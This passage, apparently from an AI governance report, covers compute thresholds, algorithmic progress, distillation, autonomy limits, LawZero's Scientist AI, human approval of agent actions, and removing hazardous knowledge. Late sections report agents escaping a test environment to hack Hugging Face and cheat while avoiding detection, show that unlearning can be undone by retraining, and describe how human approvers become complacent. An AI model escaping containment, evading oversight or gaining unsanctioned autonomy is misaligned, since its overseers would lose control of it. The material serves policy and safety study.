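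Reassessing models on a fixed schedule can miss sudden gains, because progress is uneven. By Epoch's central estimate, reasoning models brought a gain of about 10 within a single generation. A schedule therefore needs an additional trigger, such as a new kind of tool or a jump in the score on a standard set of tasks.

The last remedy is to limit how much computing users may spend. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, a limit of 2.5 million tokens would cut the length of task that the best models can reliably complete from about 14 hours to 2. Price alone won't have this effect, because a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The developer would have to enforce the limit itself, and a user could evade it by saving a summary of the work and continuing from another account. The limit would also prevent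 honest users from completing their longest tasks. A better harness can also let a model do more within the same limit. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

### Why these remedies fail once the weights are public

All these remedies work best while the developer runs the model on its own computers. The developer can then watch what customers send and receive, stop a dangerous use, lower a limit or withdraw the model. Davidson and colleagues think such monitoring could reduce the need for a large margin.

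Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), anyone with suitable hardware can run it in any configuration, certified or not, with no company counting the tokens they use. A reassessment can still show that the model has passed the limit, but the regulator can't recall the copies. Rules that cover only large training runs won't catch the improvements, because the improvements take so little compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. On that basis, fine-tuning would cost $500,000 at 1% of the training cost and $5,000 at 0.01%.

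The only safeguard left is the margin the regulator sets before release, which would have to cover everything people might add for as long as they keep copies. A threefold gain each year would compound to a factor of 243 over five years. The figure may be much lower if returns diminish, but nobody knows by how much. A developer that wants to publish its weights should therefore face a lower cap than one that keeps them private. If thieves copy a private model, its developer is in the same position as one that published the weights.

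## Why a fixed limit on training compute weakens over time

Most laws and proposals on frontier AI set thresholds for training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), rather than for capability. A regulator can state such a threshold as a single number, and a developer can tell before a training run starts whether the run will stay below it. But developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit allows increasingly capable models.

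### Why regulators count compute

*Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) gives three reasons for using compute as a stand-in for capability. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Compute is easy to measure and audit once everyone agrees on the counting rules. It also requires scarce hardware. One company makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, another makes nearly all the chips, and a handful of firms design them.

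A developer estimates a training run's compute in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Scher and colleagues calculate that the sixteen chips, running at half that speed, would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years.

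Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they settle for limiting compute because capability is hard to predict. Compute is only a rough proxy for capability. Each major GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A limit on pretraining compute set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the stronger model.

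### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Some compute thresholds are caps that forbid larger runs, while others only trigger duties for developers who cross them. The thresholds in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, only trigger duties. So did the threshold in a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, which required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The caps all come from proposals, including Aguirre's, which is in a 2025 revision of his essay *Keep the Future Human*.

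| Source | Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents | No |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a report before release and report serious incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | No |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | The developer must report its compute | No |
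| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Nobody may train or run the model | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Inspectors must approve and monitor the run | No |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²³ | Nobody may carry out further training of this size on an existing model | Yes |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Nobody may carry out the run | Yes |

The EU threshold creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model does not pose the risks in question, and the Commission can impose the duties on a model below the threshold.

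The proposed caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, to leave some room for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that cap by mid-2025. Their proposal would let people keep using those models, but not retrain them heavily. Another draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

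In 2023, Aguirre did not set a specific limit on training compute, but he argued for stopping near the level of the best models of the time, which he put at about 10²⁵ FLOP. He later proposed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than had been used to train any model. This was about a hundred times the earlier level, and the increase in effective compute was larger because algorithms had improved in between.

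### How a fixed limit erodes

Scher and colleagues cite arms control as a precedent for numerical limits. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons underground. That limit applied to the bomb's output, so better engineering could not weaken it. A limit on training compute applies to an input, so it weakens as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

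Let g be the factor by which algorithms improve each year (not, as in earlier sections, the capability a model gains after assessment). If g is 3, a developer can reach this year's capability next year with a third of the compute. After t years, a fixed cap C0 permits effective compute of

C0·g^t,

measured by the algorithms of the starting date. To hold capability constant instead, the regulator has to lower the cap to

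C0 / g^t.

For a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives:

| Years | Effective compute if the cap stays fixed, g = 3 | Effective compute if the cap stays fixed, g = 6 | Cap that holds capability constant, g = 3 | Cap that holds capability constant, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

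Scher and colleagues left a factor-of-three buffer below DeepSeek-V3, which would last one year at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 6. Improvements to finished models shorten this further. If those add another factor of three a year to g = 3 and the two gains multiply, the buffer would last only six months.

### How fast algorithms improve

Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of g in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training data becomes more useful over time. Training compute is about 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. If better methods let developers reach the same loss with two-thirds of the parameters and half the data, they need only a third of the compute.

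Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which makes g a little under 3. When they pooled the ten versions of their model that predicted best, the median halving time was 7.8 months, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months, which corresponds to values of g from 256 down to 1.6. After three years, the cap that holds capability constant would be about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the slow end of that range and 6 × 10¹⁷ at the fast end. The fast end is implausible as a lasting rate, but a regulator could not set a schedule with much confidence from these data alone.

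In 2025, Ho and other colleagues put models' scores on many tests onto a common scale. Their new estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than the earlier one, though broadly consistent with it.

There may be no single value of g. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). At the performance of a small model trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested together gave a gain of about 7.9-fold over the LSTM, an older type of network. The 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, and small-scale measurements left a factor of at least 290 unexplained.

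Their explanation is that some gains grow with the size of the training run. Suppose that the distance to the lowest possible loss shrinks with training compute C as C^(−0.10) under an old method and as C^(−0.15) under a new one. A run of 100 units with the new method then matches an old run of 1,000, a tenfold gain. A new run of 10,000 units matches an old run of a million, a hundredfold gain. The gain from switching from LSTMs to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, also grew with compute. This switch accounts for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at the compute levels of 2023. A better balance between model size and amount of data accounts for most of the rest.

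At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been only a factor of about 20, or 1.35 a year, which is less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would have brought through better hardware. A low cap may therefore weaken more slowly than a high one. The formula C0 / g^t assumes the same g at every scale, so a regulator who applies it with a g measured on large models may lower the cap further than necessary. A ban on large runs would also make it harder to discover which new methods pay off only at large scale. But the finding that gains are smaller at small scale is extrapolated upwards from small experiments and mostly reflects one change of architecture, and the next such change could behave differently.

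Estimates are much higher for catch-up progress, which means using less compute to match a capability that another developer has already reached. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute looked for the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each score on a broad index with the least training compute. He roughly estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. At that rate, a cap meant to hold capability constant would have to fall from 10²⁵ FLOP to between 2.4 × 10²¹ and 4.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP over three years.

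These estimates measure different things. Ho's 2024 figure covers only pretraining, ends in 2023 and describes an average trend in predicting text. Scher's figure covers a period when developers greatly improved the training that follows pretraining, and it tracks the most efficient model at each capability level. Catching up is also easier than going first, because the follower knows that the goal is reachable and can learn from models that have reached it. A figure closer to Ho's seems more relevant if a regulator wants to know how quickly the best-funded developer will outgrow a cap. Scher's catch-up figure is more relevant to how soon a small company could reach today's capability.

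The value of g need not stay constant either. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho's group that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, a jump equal to about two years of ordinary progress. AI may contribute to the next jump. OpenAI says that AI already contributed meaningful parts of the design of its latest models, according to the Free Press Journal.

### Who benefits from better algorithms

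*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that everyone gets more performance from a given investment.

They illustrate both effects with a dangerous ability, "Capability X", and developers of different sizes. The developer with the most compute reaches X first. As efficiency improves, a developer with a moderate budget also reaches it, but by then the largest developer has reached higher performance. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 25 months behind at g = 3 and 15 months behind at g = 6. At the catch-up rates of 16 and 60, the delay is only 10 and 7 months. During the delay, the leader may discover the danger and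 others can prepare for it.

Under a fixed cap, a developer already at the limit can still train a better model each year as training methods become more efficient. If the cap also stops the leader from using more compute than its rivals, several developers may reach a given capability level at nearly the same time, with little warning for anyone. This drawback exists even when everyone obeys the cap, though it is smaller than that of letting the leader go far beyond what anyone can assure.

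The access effect most weakens thresholds that trigger duties. Scher and colleagues would leave a week's run on 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At g = 3, such a run would match a 10²⁴ FLOP run, their threshold for a ban, in a little over four years, and at g = 6 in about two and a half.

Aguirre calculated in 2023 that one high-end gaming card would need over 1,000 years to perform 10²⁵ operations. If training efficiency tripled every year, an equivalent run on the same card would take about six days after ten years. Gundlach and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt this extrapolation, because a six-day run on one card is small and efficiency gains at small scale have been much slower. But if the extrapolation were even roughly right, regulators would have to monitor ordinary computers to enforce the cap.

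### Learning from a stronger model

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model learns from worked answers that it might never have produced itself. The compute used to produce the stronger model is not part of the small model's training run.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how effective it can be to train small models on a large model's output. It fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by its large model R1. One of the small models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples.

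The fine-tuning took little compute. If each example contained 5,000 tokens and was used twice, the model processed 8 billion tokens. By the formula 6·N·D, that required about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, well below the lowest threshold in the table. Training R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The remedy depends on which compute the regulator counts. The EU AI Act's explanatory text counts the compute used to generate synthetic data for a model's training. That closes little of the gap, because writing the examples takes far less compute than training the model that writes them. Aguirre would also count all the compute that went into any existing network used to build the model. Under that rule, R1's 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count toward the total for any model distilled from it, putting that model over the cap of Scher and colleagues. But someone has to prove where the training examples came from, and copied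 text doesn't carry a reliable mark of its origin. A strict version of the rule would also cover a weak model that had learned from only a few of a strong model's answers.

Distillation mainly passes on what another model can already do, so a cap in force from the start would leave no teacher model above the cap to learn from. The cap Scher and colleagues propose would leave dozens, because models trained before the agreement stay in use and many of them are public.

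### How to keep the limit from weakening

The obvious remedy is to lower the cap as algorithms improve, and the main proposals allow this. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, at first only the United States and China, approved it. The agency Aguirre proposes could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if strong safety guarantees justified that. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold to account for better algorithms. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

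A falling cap requires a good estimate of g. If the regulator assumes g is 3 and it is actually 6, then after three years developers at the cap have eight times the effective compute the regulator intended to allow. If g is actually 1.5, the cap is eight times too strict by then. The regulator could correct the schedule by testing models trained close to the limit. The draft agreement provides for such tests and uses their results to inform the thresholds.

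A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because it applies to more people with smaller machines. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think it would be hard below 100. *Keep the Future Human* cites a finding that the same computing performance costs about 30% less each year, so even a cap lowered exactly in step with algorithmic progress would apply to more and more owners of ordinary equipment.

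The draft agreement would therefore restrict research to hold g down. The restrictions would cover better training methods for general-purpose systems, ways to spread training over many sites, and improvements in AI chips and chip manufacturing. Officials would classify each restricted activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning open to monitoring. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. Any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list.

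Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it on the grounds that a limit on compute alone leaves algorithms free to improve, that a sudden jump could overtake any schedule, and that some approach other than deep learning might need very little compute. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could keep in touch with them. They also point to US law, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private, though the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

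Restricting research into training methods is the remedy that most directly addresses why the compute limit weakens, but it is also the most intrusive. Such research is harder to detect than uranium enrichment, which requires a large plant, because a new training method may be a few lines of code or a remark in a conversation. General research is also hard to separate from specific research, since a better way to train a medical model may work for any model. If most progress comes from rare changes like the transformer, the restriction has to stop nearly all of them, because one success could undo years of enforcement.

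Limits on hardware work mainly against the access effect. Under the draft agreement, any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors could restrict the connections between chips so that people could run existing models but not train large new ones. These limits would make it harder for someone outside the system to exploit better algorithms, although how well inspectors could detect cheating is a separate problem. They would not stop authorised developers from getting more out of each permitted operation.

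The last option is to cap measured ability instead of compute. Better algorithms cannot erode such a cap, because it applies to what the model can do. A limit based on perplexity has part of this advantage. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. But perplexity misses improvements made after pretraining, and tests of dangerous abilities cannot begin until a model exists.

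Compute is more useful for deciding which developers must test their models. A regulator could require every developer above a modest compute threshold to run tests during training, and use the results to decide whether the run may continue. Setting the threshold too low does limited harm, because the developer of a harmless model only has to pay for some tests. The threshold must still fall as algorithms improve, or developers of small but highly capable models would never have to test them.

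## Limiting autonomy and generality instead of intelligence

Limits on compute or perplexity restrict how intelligent a model becomes. Some researchers would instead let intelligence rise and limit how much a system does on its own or how many kinds of work it can do. They reason that the worst dangers require several properties at once, so limiting one property may be enough.

### Danger from a combination of properties

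In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the overlap of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, where intelligence means competence at a task. A system with only one of these properties is fairly easy to control. AlphaFold is better than any person at its one task, but it does nothing else and takes no actions. A robotic lawnmower works without supervision, but it can only mow lawns.

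Systems with two of the properties are more powerful but still lack something:

| Strong properties | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and intelligence | A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver | It can do nothing except drive |
| Generality and intelligence | OpenAI's o3 model, answering questions in a chat window | It relies on a person to act on its answers |
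| Autonomy and generality | An early agent built on GPT-4 | It fails at many of the tasks it attempts |

Aguirre uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that remain controllable tools for people, and argues in *Keep the Future Human* that they can provide almost everything people want from AGI.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also attribute the danger from autonomous systems to a combination of properties, with a longer list that includes access to outside systems, persistence and weak safeguards. But they point out that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. A model can help someone make a weapon just by answering questions. Limiting autonomy therefore protects much less against misuse than against loss of control.

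### Tiered standards

In February 2025, the Future of Life Institute turned Aguirre's scheme into a proposal for safety standards. A system's tier is how many of three properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, it has to a high degree. Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out multi-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope, does tasks it wasn't trained for and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at what it does best, which for a general model means across a broad range of tasks.

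| Tier | Strong properties | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | A safety audit by national authorities, including attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Two | Registration with a national authority | An approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | Advance approval of a safety and security plan | A certified formal proof that the system meets its specification, including controllability and a kill switch nobody can remove |

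A fourth tier prohibits any system above Aguirre's compute limit.

The tiers are easy to understand, but counting properties is a crude way to measure risk. A toxin-designing program as narrow as AlphaFold would be in Tier 1, the same tier as the lawnmower. A system slightly below the bar on all three properties would be in Tier 0 and face no requirements.

The training requirements are also hard to apply, because autonomy often comes from software that a developer adds after training. A regulator may not know whether a planned model belongs in Tier 2 or Tier 3. The regulator would then have to assume the higher tier or accept the developer's promise not to build an agent.

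The institute placed o3 in Tier 2. Today's best models, running in agent software, appear to meet all three definitions, which would put them in Tier 3. Nobody can formally prove that a model of that size is controllable, so its developer could not deploy it as an agent. The developer could still offer the same model as a chat assistant under Tier 2 if it could show that the risk of major harm was low enough, though that would be very difficult.

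### Ways to limit each property

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets out research priorities in AI safety and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adopts the same three properties and describes a way to limit each.

One recommended way to limit autonomy is sandboxing, which restricts how an agent can affect the outside world. A sandboxed coding agent might work on a copy of a program, with no internet access and no way to change the version customers use.

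The main method for limiting generality is machine unlearning, which suppresses a model's abilities in a hazardous field. This limits generality only in a narrow sense, since a model that has lost its knowledge of dangerous viruses may remain competent in every other subject.

To limit intelligence, developers would match the model to the difficulty and danger of the work. A weaker model can handle common chatbot requests for simple facts, summaries or ideas. Weaker models are also cheaper, so companies have a commercial reason to use them. However, someone can split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, and a system that routes each question separately may not detect the harmful task.

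Such methods are not always reliable or competitive in practical use. How much they can achieve depends on the design of the whole system.

### Narrow services instead of one general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single mind with goals. In *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, Lee (2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources and time. A service may be far better than any person at its task. In Drexler's view, agents are one product among many, and progress does not depend on them.

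A company looking for a new drug could use one service to propose molecules, another to predict their side effects and a third to plan laboratory tests. Researchers would pass the results from one service to the next and decide what to do with them. They would not give any service the open-ended goal of curing a disease.

This design would let developers use much of aviation's method. They could specify each service's task, test it on representative cases and limit its computing time and access to data. They could also check its output with a second, separately trained service. A(t) might then be quite high for a single service, even if it were low for a general agent.

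Certifying each AI service separately does not cover what the services can do together. Drexler's slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), describe the automated development of new services as itself a form of general intelligence. If a company can quickly produce a service for any task, its services are collectively as general as AGI. Besides certifying each service, someone would have to assess the connections between them, and reassess those connections whenever the company added a service.

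Developers have also mostly built general models rather than narrow ones, because adapting one model to thousands of uses costs less than building thousands of separate systems. Drexler later wrote that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his broad account of AI development still fitted well.

### A predictor that does not act

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, and his colleagues proposed a different design, "Scientist AI," which would be general and highly intelligent but have no goals. That June, he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero divides agency into the means to act on the world, the pursuit of goals, and intelligence. It wants to limit the means and the goals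 while increasing intelligence.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the design, which works roughly as follows:

1. Developers sort the training data. They record measurements, proven mathematics and the results of running code as facts. They record everything else as something a particular source said, so "this drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer said that this drug is safe".
2. They train a predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It has to explain why people say what they say, and it gets no reward for imitating them or pleasing them.
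3. A user enters a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and the predictor computes a probability, q.
4. Before the user sees q, the predictor estimates how likely certain harms are if the system releases the answer, and how likely they are if it doesn't.
5. The surrounding software releases q only if the added risk is small enough:

P(harm if q is released) − P(harm if q is withheld) ≤ τ,

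where τ is a threshold that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but also estimates that releasing this answer has a 30% chance of causing harm, so the software withholds it.

A predictor can influence the world even if it only answers questions. If it announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Rewarding the predictor for such successes might teach it to cause the events it predicts. LawZero therefore requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning the training signal doesn't depend on what happens as a result of the predictor's answers. The developers score the predictor only against a fixed set of data.

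Bengio's team published a mathematical safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). It bounds the probability that the guarded predictor causes harm, on the assumption that training does not make dangerous predictors much more common than they were among comparable predictors at the start. A simplified version shows how this assumption works. If a fraction ρ of the comparable predictors are dangerous, and training makes a dangerous one at most k times as likely as its share, then the chance of ending up with one is at most

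k × ρ.

With ρ at one in a billion and k at 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers, which training does not encourage.

Like a formal proof, this argument does not depend on whether the system recognises a test. But the bound is only as reliable as the values of k and ρ, and developers can't measure these directly in a large network. LawZero itself says the assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing. The guardrail also protects only against harms the designers have listed and the predictor can forecast.

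LawZero also wants to use the predictor to supervise agents built by others. *AI Safety* (2026) describes how the predictor could estimate the risk of an agent's proposed action, with other software permitting the action only if the estimate is below a set threshold. Bengio has said that such a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. LawZero would therefore need funding to train a predictor on the scale of the frontier models. The combined system would also be an agent, so the safety case for the predictor would not be enough to certify it.

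### A general model whose actions need approval

Developers can also keep today's models and have a person review each action before it happens. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email or changing a file, and the software around it carries it out only if someone approves. The software also records the decision.

The software can provide strong assurance that no action on a given list happens without approval, because the program is small enough for engineers to test this thoroughly or even prove it. They can't prove that the approved actions are harmless. That depends on whether the approver understands them, which becomes less likely as the model's work becomes more expert.

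Approval also takes time. Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each propose 500 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, the company needs more than 50 people checking actions for eight hours a day. If they catch 95% of the harmful actions, about one gets through every four days. If they start clicking "approve" without reading and catch only 20%, four get through each day. The reviewers have little to keep them alert, because 9,999 of every 10,000 requests are harmless. In a 2010 review of research on people who supervise automated systems, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice does not prevent it.

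The usual remedy for excessive approval requests is to ask only when an action is hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion. People can then read each request properly. But someone has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and an agent can do damage through a series of steps that each look minor.

The autonomy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends heavily on its settings. On Toh and Jain's scale from 0 to 4, it is at Level 2 when it works through a plan and asks a programmer to approve its edits and commands. It is at Level 3 when the programmer turns off the approval requests and leaves it to work for hours. It can also start other agents to handle parts of a job, which is a feature of Level 4, though it does so within limits the programmer has set. A limit on autonomy, like a certificate, therefore has to apply to a whole configuration, and a single user can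 quickly raise the level by changing the settings.

### How tools become agents

Developers can turn a tool into an agent by adding little more than a harness, but doing so can make the model less safe. The Singapore Consensus reports that models are often more likely to comply with harmful requests as agents than as chatbots, so safety evidence about the chatbot does not apply to the agent.

Demand for agents is also strong. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that systems that only inform people will be less efficient and less valuable than systems that act. A tool that finds a fault in a program has to wait for a person to try a fix and report what happened, while an agent can try twenty fixes in the meantime. Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent, because they can learn from the results of their own actions and improve how they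 learn. If he is right, a developer that gives up autonomy in its systems will also fall behind in intelligence.

One reply to Gwern is that training on fixed data is still a very efficient way to turn computing power into ability, so a developer can get much of a model's intelligence this way before adding any autonomy. That makes an intelligent tool feasible, but it gives companies no reason to stop there. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* says that developers are deliberately making their systems more agentic because customers want this and it makes business sense. In an interview summarised in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), Bengio also acknowledged that most leading laboratories still bet on autonomous agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

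A tool could recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the owner's resources. These include the tool, which may be better at the work than anyone else available, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner can refuse, and designers can forbid such plans. But the owner would give up a lot by refusing a good plan, and may not notice if a complicated plan gives the system more power indirectly.

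Agents can also gain autonomy that nobody gave them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes the agents in recent incidents as escaping containment to cheat on their tasks while trying to avoid detection.

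### Permissions are easier to withdraw than abilities

Supporters of limits on autonomy can answer that permissions are still much easier to manage than abilities. An administrator can cut off an agent's access to a bank account in seconds and check a log to see how the agent used it. To remove an ability, developers must change the model, and if the model then fails a test of that ability, this does not prove that the ability is gone. Operators can also grant permissions gradually, for example by letting an agent read files for a month before letting it edit them.

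A companion report to the Singapore Consensus builds on this advantage. Its ten principles for managing agents include least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), a traceable identity, records that auditors can check, and a reliable way to interrupt the agent. These measures would make accidents less damaging, and companies could apply most of them now.

The advantage disappears once other people have the weights. Even on the developer's own computers, it shrinks as the model becomes more capable, because withdrawing a permission doesn't limit what an agent can obtain by breaking through its restrictions. That grows with the agent's skill at hacking and persuading people, which are forms of intelligence.

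A limit on autonomy can therefore raise the assured level, A(t), for models that are too weak to escape their restrictions. A developer could reasonably let such a model become more intelligent in medicine or engineering while keeping its permissions narrow. If a model can break into well-defended systems, the developer first has to either show that the restrictions will hold against it or reduce its ability to break in.

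## Removing hazardous knowledge instead of limiting general capability

A developer can also use a targeted cap, which limits a model's knowledge of one hazardous field without changing its general ability or its permissions. The model could discuss cancer drugs or vaccine schedules as well as an uncapped model, but would have too little knowledge of weapons biology to help anyone make a weapon.

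If developers could limit a model's knowledge of one field while its other capabilities improved, they could keep arguing in a safety case that the model is unable to cause harm in that field. OpenAI can no longer make this inability argument for GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks.

### Unlearning, and how much came back

To check whether a model is ignorant of weapons biology, testers need questions that don't teach the subject. In 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues published WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge related to the dangerous material, such as laboratory techniques with legitimate uses, but leave out the dangerous material itself. A model that fails them probably lacks the more dangerous knowledge too.

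The same researchers proposed an unlearning method for finished models, RMU, which became a standard point of comparison. It works roughly like this:

1. Collect texts from the hazardous field and a separate set of ordinary texts.
2. Adjust the model so that hazardous text pushes its internal activity towards a random pattern, which garbles its answers.
3. At the same time, keep its internal activity on ordinary text close to what it was before.

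RMU lowered scores on the biology questions almost to the level of guessing and had little effect on general tests. But most of the knowledge was still in the model. Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had seemed to remove. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods and recovered 88% of the original accuracy by retraining the models. They measured accuracy on facts left out of the retraining, so the models must still have known those facts after unlearning.

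A low WMDP score after unlearning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the hazardous capability. Training a finished model seems mostly to change whether it uses its knowledge, and a little more training can reverse that change.

### Filtering the training data

A model can't reveal what it never learned, so researchers turned to the text it learns from. The most thorough public experiment is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, who work mainly at the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. They filtered the data in stages:

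1. A language model picked out technical terms from about 15,000 papers on sensitive biology, which gave a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. A simple program flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total.
3. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back.
4. The researchers trained new models from scratch on the remaining text.

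Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest filtering, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had flagged.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strictly filtered one 35.4%, while guessing would score about 25%. In a harder format, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, filtering lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%. The filter therefore removed about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing in the first format and all of it in the second. The average score on four general tests barely changed, from 56.1% to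 55.5%.

The filtered models also resisted retraining on up to 305 million tokens of sensitive biology text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards that developers add after training can withstand. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly weakened those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Ordinary customers often retrain models for their own work, so they could remove such a safeguard by accident.

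Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained a medium-sized model on the rest. Filtering lowered the score on hazardous WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, eliminating about a third of the advantage over guessing, with no significant drop on harmless tests. They did not test whether the effect survives retraining.

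They also compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate on their test documents, but it was too expensive to run on the whole training set. They tried using it to double-check a cheaper classifier's choices, but the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. A filter can therefore do well on sample documents and still fail on real web text, so a certifier would have to test the trained model as well as the filter.

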